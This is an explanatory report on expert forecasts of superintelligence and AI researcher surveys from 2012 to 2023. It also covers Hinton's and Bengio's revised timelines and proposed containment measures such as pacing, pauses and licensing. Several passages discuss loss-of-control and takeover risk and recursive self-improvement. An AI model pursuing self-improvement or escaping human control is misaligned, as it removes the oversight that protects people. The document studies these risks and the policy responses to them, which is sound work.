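# Expert forecasts of superintelligence within a decade and the case for containment

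## What experts are asked to predict, and what containment means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Since 2023 many AI researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have brought forward the dates at which they expect it, or expect the human-level AI that might lead to it, and some now name 2027 or 2028. Over the same years campaigners, scientists, company staff and governments have proposed or adopted measures that would slow the technology, restrict it or forbid it. Containment is a convenient name for all these measures together. (Engineers also use the word for locking a single AI system inside a secure computer, which is a different matter.)

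We need to check whether experts came to expect superintelligence within a decade and, if so, which experts. We also need to check whether that change in opinion led to the measures to contain it, or whether something else did.

### Four different targets

The definition of superintelligence above is close to one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014, which he and Vincent Müller repeat in their survey paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Bostrom describes a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sets a higher standard. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

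Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review for the American research organization RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It lists eight definitions in circulation, including one that requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually everything, which comes close to what other people call superintelligence. The choice of word can also be a business decision. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Microsoft describes its own goal as "humanist superintelligence".

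Surveys of researchers use two further terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labor as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and both ask when the technology becomes feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. An earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, defined HLMI more loosely as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

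A forecast date for one of these targets can't be used as a forecast for another. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow HLMI. The median answer was 10 percent within two years of HLMI and 60 percent within thirty. A researcher who agrees with those figures and is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 would give superintelligence a 10 percent chance by 2032, with the odds passing 50 percent at some point between then and 2060. Even these figures overstate the chance of superintelligence, because the question also counted machines that were only vastly cheaper than people.

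Forecasters may also have different events in mind when they use the same word. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it visibly changes the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster, but a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

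### What a timeline is

People in the field call a forecast of this kind a timeline. Ideally, it is a curve that gives a probability for each year, such as 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Reports usually reduce the curve to a median, which can mean two things. One forecaster's median is the year by which that person gives a 50 percent chance. A group's median is the middle answer when all the members' answers are put in order.

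| Forecaster | Year by which they give a 50 percent chance | Chance they give by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2029 | 80% |
| Ben | 2031 | 70% |
| Carla | 2036 | 50% |
| David | 2050 | 25% |
| Emil | 2100 | 10% |

Ana's median is 2029. The group's median is 2036, which is Carla's answer, and from December 2026 that counts as "within a decade". If Carla had said 2038, the group's median would fall outside the decade, even though the other four forecasts would be the same. The group's median also does not show that Emil and Ana disagree by 71 years.

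Grace and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, then average the curves. The average of the right-hand column is 47 percent, so this method would put the same five people's 50 percent date slightly after 2036.

### Who the experts are

The largest expert surveys are of researchers who publish at AI conferences, 2,778 of whom responded to Grace and colleagues. These researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues point out that nothing suggests they are unusually skilled at forecasting.

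Employees of frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models, see new systems before outsiders do, but they also have careers and often money at stake. Sarma and colleagues warn that evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes largely from these employees, who have reasons to exaggerate the effect. The warning applies even more to chief executives, who use their forecasts to raise capital.

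AI safety specialists study how advanced AI could go wrong. Presumably many of them entered the field because they already thought powerful AI was coming, so their agreement on early dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on short-range questions, in any subject. A 2022 tournament put one AGI question to 89 superforecasters and to 80 specialists, some in AI and some in threats to human survival. The question was whether Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI exists by a given year, and Convergence Analysis, a research group, compares the medians:

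| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI specialists | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Specialists in threats to human survival | 10% | 48% | 90% |

These figures are old and matter here only because they show how far apart the groups were. For 2030, the groups' figures differ by a factor of nine or ten.

Finally, policy specialists work on what governments should do and tend to rely on other people's forecasts, so their advice depends on the forecasts they are given. In exercises held in 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had left. Predicting an early date does not prove inside knowledge, since the general public does it too. Convergence Analysis also reports a 2023 poll of 1,099 Americans in which the median respondent expected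 superintelligence in five years.

### Framing, selection and the missing track record

A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from the wording of a question. The 2023 survey contains a startling one. Anyone who thinks machines will do every task better than people should expect them to do every occupation better at about the same time. Yet the combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the labor question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have thought of adoption in spite of the instructions. None of this obviously adds up to 70 years. (Sarma and colleagues, in describing this gap, quote the looser HLMI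 wording of the 2012–2013 survey. Language models drafted most of their text before staff checked it, and for exact definitions it is safer to go back to the surveys.)

A subtler change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability within a given number of years. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second group's answers implied 34 years. Nobody knows which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts, so the researchers gave them equal weight.

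Selection effects arise when the people who answer differ from the group they are supposed to represent. If Emil thinks the subject silly and deletes the invitation, the group's median falls from 2036 to somewhere between 2031 and 2036, although nobody has changed their mind. Only 15 percent of those contacted took part in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, who kept the invitations vague and offered everyone $50. They looked for signs of bias and found none big enough to matter much. This is reassuring about who responded, but it doesn't settle whether people who make a career in AI were optimists about AI to begin with, a possibility that Sarma and colleagues also raise.

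The hardest problem is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had already failed. Forecasters also tend to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year, though the evidence for this is thin. Superforecasters have track records, but on short-term, well-specified questions.

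AI has already reached some smaller milestones, however. In 2023 the combined forecast put AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. Less than three years later, Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI proof for one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Sceptics usually accuse the researchers of expecting progress too soon, but on this question they expected it far too late. This does not show that they are equally wrong about AGI.

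Sarma and colleagues conclude that the shift in forecasts toward earlier dates is a robust signal, since surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it, but that specific dates are weak signals. This seems right, though they also note that forecasters and laboratories share friends and incentives, so the methods are less independent than a simple count would suggest.

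### Why many people count from automated AI research

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in capability. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out the modern version of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. As AI gets better at research, it adds to the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI, and the cycle repeats. Software matters most in the short run because a company can use an improved model at once, whereas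 new chips take years. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI were as good as expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the standard equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds further progress. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and in the equation A becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this last result depends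 largely on the form of the equation. Other formulas grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, and a true singularity requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink toward zero.

Chan and colleagues report estimates of a closely related quantity, with the same threshold of 1, that lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the quantity stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed the process, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Those conditions may well not hold. Long training runs, tasks that resist automation, and limits on compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI) could all hold the process back. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Genewein and colleagues add that self-improvement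 may stall for lack of good enough ways to judge the results.

People who believe in the loop expect superintelligence soon after AI research is automated. Someone who expects automation in 2028 and a fast explosion will forecast superintelligence in 2028 or 2029. Sarma and colleagues also describe a school that expects bottlenecks to persist for a decade or more after full automation. A member of that school could also expect automation in 2028 but forecast superintelligence in 2040. In the 2023 survey, 29 percent of researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, 47 percent thought it was unlikely to be, and the rest gave it about even odds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) still describes the field as divided.

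### Measures of containment, from mild to strict

| Measure | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | Companies tell a government what their systems can do and let outsiders test them. They may still build and release what they like. |
| Licensing of releases | A company needs official permission before it releases a model, though not before it builds one. |
| Pacing | Companies deliberately improve their best systems more slowly than they could, without stopping. |
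| Pause | Companies stop some or all work on more capable systems, for a fixed time or until they meet safety thresholds. |
| Conditional prohibition | Nobody may build superintelligence until certain conditions hold, such as agreement among scientists that it is safe. |
| Treaty with verification | States bind themselves to a common limit and check that the others keep to it. |

Chan and colleagues want governments to immediately consider the mildest of these, standard reports on how much of their AI research companies have automated. Pacing became a common term in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,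 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down in case it ever became necessary, which is a much smaller request than asking for a slowdown. Ord's examples of possible restrictions include a firmer kind of pacing, a limit on how much capability may rise in a month.

The order in the table is only rough, because a measure's force also depends on who can compel whom. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a pause. In the weakest, developers stop voluntarily under public pressure. In the two middle versions, they either agree among themselves to stop in certain conditions, or submit to a common auditor and all stop if any one model fails. In the strongest, the law requires them to test their models and stop if they find dangerous capabilities. A voluntary pause may bind a company less than a reporting law with heavy fines. Scope also matters. A prohibition on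 superintelligence could leave every existing product unaffected, while a pacing rule would affect the next model from every leading company.

Stricter controls also have to be based on something measurable. Many proposals use compute, since chips and data centers are easier to observe than intelligence. Sarma and colleagues consider compute a crude stand-in, because the same amount can yield quite different capabilities and companies can design around a threshold.

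It is much harder to show that a forecast caused a measure than that it came first. Forecasts do influence events. Sarma and colleagues observe that predictions of early AGI attract investment and talent as well as the attention of regulators. But a government may act because of an accident, a cyberattack or a rival's progress, and might have acted whatever the forecasters said. The best evidence of a link is a decision-maker who gives an expected date as the reason, preferably in the text of the measure.

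## 2012 to 2023: surveys of researchers, from a stable date to a sudden shift

In five surveys between 2012 and 2023, AI researchers estimated when machines would match or outdo people at their work. The first survey used a small, mixed sample and a loose definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The later ones all recruited researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 questionnaires were nearly identical, so comparing their results can show whether opinion changed.

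| Fieldwork | People approached | Replies | Response rate | 50 percent chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Four groups, from philosophers to the most-cited AI authors | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 2061 |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524, of which 296 usable | 20% | 2060 (definition changed) |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
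| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, uses the looser definition of HLMI, which requires a machine to do most human professions rather than all of them. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. The abstract gives the 50 percent date as "around 2040-2050" because the four groups of respondents gave different dates.

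| Group | Replies | 50 percent chance of HLMI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Two conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

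The people from the AGI conferences supplied 42 percent of the replies, and the overall median for HLMI is exactly theirs. Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that the field should return to general intelligence, so they were hardly a neutral sample. The same goes for the often-repeated finding that experts expected superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. That is true of the pooled answers, but the most-cited authors thought it no better than a coin toss. (Superintelligence here meant machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions.)

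Skeptics may also have been less likely to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle much. Respondents could also tick "never" instead of naming a year. About 4 percent did so for the 50 percent mark and 16.5 percent for the 90 percent mark, and the medians exclude these answers.

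Surveying a different group could produce very different answers. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field, organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent said more than fifty years and another 41 percent said never. That target is harder than Müller and Bostrom's, but the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

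### A date that stayed near 2060

The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. Grace and colleagues reported a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date for a 50% chance was 2060. Because the date had barely moved in six years, the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 38, so respondents were not just repeating the same number of years.

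In late 2019, between these two surveys, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues polled authors from the same two conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They also got 2060, but for when machines could collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a lower bar than "every task", so people should expect machines to reach it sooner. Either the researchers of 2019 were a little less optimistic than those of 2016, or they didn't pay much attention to the definition. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with its own.

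Part of the 2019 study avoids this problem, because Zhang and colleagues put the original question again to the 352 people who had responded in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers. Collectively, these 49 people gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062 when asked in 2016, and by 2076 when asked in 2019. The difference is not statistically significant with so few people, but it doesn't suggest that they had come to expect HLMI sooner. Forecasts for particular milestones could still change a lot. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while the new respondents in 2019 expected it by 2034.

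The 2016 result for HLMI appears in the literature as 2058, 2061 or 2062, all from the same set of replies. Grace and colleagues average the respondents' probabilities for each year, which gives 2061. Zhang and colleagues describe each respondent's curve by its shape and scale, then draw a single curve from the median shape and median scale, which gives 2058. The figure of 2062 covers only the 49 people they matched. These differences matter little unless a date found by one method is subtracted from a date found by another.

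Researchers' forecast for full automation of labor moved 28 years later, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, while their date for HLMI remained stable.

### Thirteen years in one step

AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023. It added three conferences and a journal to the original two venues and wrote to about 20,000 authors. The combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

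The larger and broader sample apparently did not produce the change by itself, since the 58 percent of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as the rest. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents who gave years instead of probabilities and found it far too large to be due to chance.

But the shift was uneven. The year by which the forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. These researchers had already thought very early arrival possible, and they now thought it only slightly more likely. The big change was in the middle of the curve, as many of them stopped expecting HLMI to arrive as late as the second half of the century.

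The reason researchers changed their minds is less clear. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. The expected dates for these became one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but one year is still small compared with the thirteen-year shift. Researchers also did not report a sudden speedup in their own fields. In 2023, 60 percent said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first, compared with 56 percent in 2022 and 67 percent in 2016.

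All this looks more like a change in general outlook than a bottom-up recalculation. In the year before the fieldwork, ChatGPT became famous, two widely signed public warnings about AI appeared, and governments began to discuss regulation. The respondents had seen what the new systems could do, but they had also spent months hearing other people say that everything was about to change, and the survey cannot separate the two influences.

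### How the answers became one curve

In 2023, as before, respondents supplied either years or probabilities, depending on which form of the question they received. Their raw answers are more informative than the headline date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives these medians:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
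| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

The first three rows suggest that researchers expected HLMI in about 2043, but the next three, which come from people drawn at random from the same pool, suggest 2063.

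To combine the two halves, Grace and colleagues averaged the curves they had fitted to each person's answers. The headline date is the year in which this average passes 50 percent. For HLMI, the average across 1,714 respondents reached 20 percent in 2031, 50 percent in 2047 and 80 percent in 2110.

The gamma curve they used has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a person's answers. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98 percent. A gamma curve also always climbs toward 100 percent, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never come. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that match the answers exactly, the group's result hardly changed.

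The choice of average has more effect. When asked about full automation within 50 years, the median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance, but the mean was 25 percent because a minority gave much higher figures. Using the mean therefore lets confident respondents raise the early part of the curve. Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very little confidence, and would merge the answers on HLMI and full automation into one forecast. This gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The same answers now produce a middle date 26 years later than 2047, which is twice the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

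The single date also does not show how much the respondents disagreed. In the merged forecast, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1 percent for 2048, and another quarter gave one above 60 percent.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Full automation of labor should be feasible no later than HLMI, and possibly earlier because some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet the respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't unique to one sample.

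No individual necessarily contradicted themselves, because the organizers put the two questions to different random groups. The second group first answered questions about particular jobs, then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it, and then gave a date for all occupations. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably answer differently from people who read the words "every task" and think of nothing in particular, though this is only a guess.

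If the guess is right, it isn't obvious which date deserves more trust. Thinking about concrete cases usually improves a forecast, but a person who focuses on one occupation that is hard to automate may forget how unusual a machine that could do all the others would be. The answers on full automation were also strangely divided. For dates around 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that one large cluster of respondents put the probability near zero and another put it near certainty.

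Grace and colleagues also estimated the date a third way, by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they began working in it and projecting that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation. This gives the earlier date some support, though the projection assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far.

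Neither 2047 nor 2116 is reliable to within a decade. The change between surveys is better evidence than the dates themselves, because a bias from the wording should affect each round in roughly the same way, and both forecasts moved in the same direction from 2022 to 2023. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey quote the HLMI result (2047) far more often than the one for full automation (2116).

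### What researchers expected after HLMI

The organizers also asked about the argument that an intelligence explosion would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right. On a separate question, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within thirty.

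These answers were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The only change in this group of questions was in the median probability given to machines vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI, which rose from 50 percent in 2016 to 60 percent. Opinion about what would follow HLMI therefore changed little, even though its expected date jumped. Researchers in 2023 had not come to accept the idea of recursive self-improvement, which plays a large part in the forecasts of 2027 and 2028.

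The survey became famous for something else. Each respondent answered two questions about catastrophe, one of which came in three versions.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Share who gave at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that HLMI, if built, has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
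| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

In the last row, respondents gave a higher probability to a disaster from losing control of AI than they had given to such a disaster from any cause. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause the disaster. They presumably gave the higher figure because a named mechanism is easier to imagine. Like the inconsistency between tasks and jobs, this suggests that the exact percentages mean little. The answers still show that serious worry about AI was common among ordinary researchers in the field. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

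Worry fell between 2022 and 2023 even as the expected date came closer, judging by the one question with enough replies in both years for a proper comparison. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent to 38 percent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 percent to 9 percent. The median was 5 percent in both years.

Most of the researchers did not want AI progress to slow down. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change of speed affected all projects equally. Thirty-five percent chose somewhat or much slower, 27 percent the current speed, and 39 percent somewhat or much faster. The assumption matters for the case for containment because it removes the usual objection that a rival would race ahead. About 70 percent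 wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up only slightly from 68 percent a year earlier, although the forecast had shifted by thirteen years over the same period.

### The critics and Katja Grace's reply

Newspapers reported in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, and some of the people AI Impacts had invited to take the survey objected. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American scientific society, says he declined after reading the questions because many were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear for human survival, and some required respondents to assume that HLMI will one day exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without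 naming any mechanism.

Others were concerned about the survey's funding and who responded to it. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had.

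Katja Grace, who leads the survey, published a long reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in October 2025. It is most convincing on the charge that people worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered anything, 95 percent reached the end, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was still 5 percent. Mitchell's suspicion about juniors may correctly describe who replies, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

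A representative sample might have given a date earlier than 2047. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner and saw more risk.

Dietterich's complaint about the assumption of HLMI is fair, but it applies to only one of the four wordings in the table above. The other three concern "future AI advances" or advanced AI systems, without assuming that HLMI will be built, and they produced figures as high or higher. The results also weaken Van Erven's complaint, because the one wording that specifies something like a mechanism, loss of control, got the most pessimistic answers.

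On funding, Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to the respondents, to reduce bias. That addresses the accusation of dishonesty, but critics also worried that, even without any dishonesty, people who care about extinction will choose to ask about it. Grace thinks at least one survey should, which is hard to dispute as long as nobody treats the result as a ranking of researchers' concerns. In the same survey, 86 percent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario.

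A 2025 survey appears to contradict the earlier results. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers for their views and concluded that most were not very concerned about existential threats. AI Impacts replies that the survey had a response rate of 4 percent and that its organizers do not seem to have checked who had not responded. The two sides may disagree less than they think, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and still spend more time worrying about misinformation.

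Another doubt is that people who write 5 percent may mean a much smaller chance. In a separate study, members of the public put the probability of extinction through AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would change their answers so drastically, and notes that those who have thought most about the subject give slightly higher figures, if anything. Grace concedes that experts' predictions are unreliable and vary with the wording of the question, and the FAQ recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that call for better analysis.

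### How far away a decade still was

None of these surveys put HLMI within a decade, let alone superintelligence. The 2023 respondents who were asked about the next ten years gave HLMI a median chance of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent. Superintelligence would have to come later, and the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of HLMI. But under each form of the question, a minority of at least 15 percent thought HLMI was as likely as not by 2033.

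The latest of these figures date from October 2023. Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 in April 2026 because no newer figure had replaced it. AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024. When a forum user, AlexChalk, asked about newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace answered that the results "should be out soon". In June 2026 the AI Impacts page on the survey's methods still listed them as coming soon. Later opinions have to come from other groups, such as the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That panel is not a sample of conference authors, so its answers do not continue this series.

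## 2023 and 2024: public warnings and the first government measures

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous people in the field, both announced that human-level AI might be much closer than they had thought. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. The October 2023 survey doesn't show why so many researchers brought their dates forward, but Hinton and Bengio had already explained why they did.

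### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", a remark repeated in Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. In March he had told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now expected it in 20 years or less. On May 3 he gave a range of "5 to 20 years but without much confidence", according to *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*. In another interview, carried by Technology Times, he would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years, a range so wide that it could hardly prove wrong. Hinton thought the uncertainty was a reason to act, saying it "is why we should worry now".

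Some of Hinton's evidence came from particular AI systems. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, he told The Spectator he had been shocked that Google's PaLM model could explain why a joke was funny. He also gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms, where yellow paint fades to white within a year and every room must be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow.

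The rest of Hinton's case was about how digital minds learn. He said GPT-4 had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's hundred trillion, yet knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person, so its learning method might be better than the brain's. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he also said, in a talk that month, that identical copies of a model can pool what they learn. If 10,000 copies each study different data and then share their adjustments, every copy benefits from all of it. These arguments support the claim that machines could overtake people, but they are little help in predicting the year.

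Bengio has also given different accounts of his old forecast. It was "decades to centuries" in his essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, and about 50 years in an interview with WNYC Studios. His new forecast was "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, probably without any new design principle. Bengio had also worked for over two years on a method that might supply what was still missing, but outsiders could not easily assess this evidence. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he accepts that fundamental pieces are missing, but points to the vast sums being spent to find them.

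Bengio told Time that the two men reached similar ranges without consulting each other. But they were looking at largely the same chatbots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had drawn on separate sources.

Neither Bengio nor Hinton said that human-level AI was likely within a decade. If Bengio's 90 percent is spread evenly over 2028 to 2043, only about 30 percent falls before mid-2033. The end of his range is close to the October survey's date of 2047. Both men thought superhuman AI would follow human-level AI more or less automatically because of the advantages of digital hardware. Fortune reports that Hinton later told CBS that AGI could come in ten years or less. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Bengio saw possibilities ranging from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to much slower progress.

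In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (July 2023), Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that the prospect of advanced AI arriving in about five years was "particularly worrisome", because scientists, regulators and international organizations would probably need much longer to prepare. He asked for faster regulation, far more safety research and a ban on powerful systems that nobody could convincingly show to be safe.

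Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had roughly the same timelines but disagreed about what to do. Hinton rejected a pause as "utterly unrealistic" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He thought that stopping might be sensible, but that China would continue if America stopped, and that compliance would be hard to check. He still hoped the two countries would reach an agreement, since an AI takeover would be bad for both. According to Bengio's testimony, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had also come to expect human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades, but LeCun publicly dismissed fears of a takeover.

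### OpenAI's two statements

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most domains and produce as much as one of the largest corporations. They expected the world to eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Any project above a certain level of capability or compute would have to accept inspections, audits and limits on release. They also suggested limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year, an early version of pacing.

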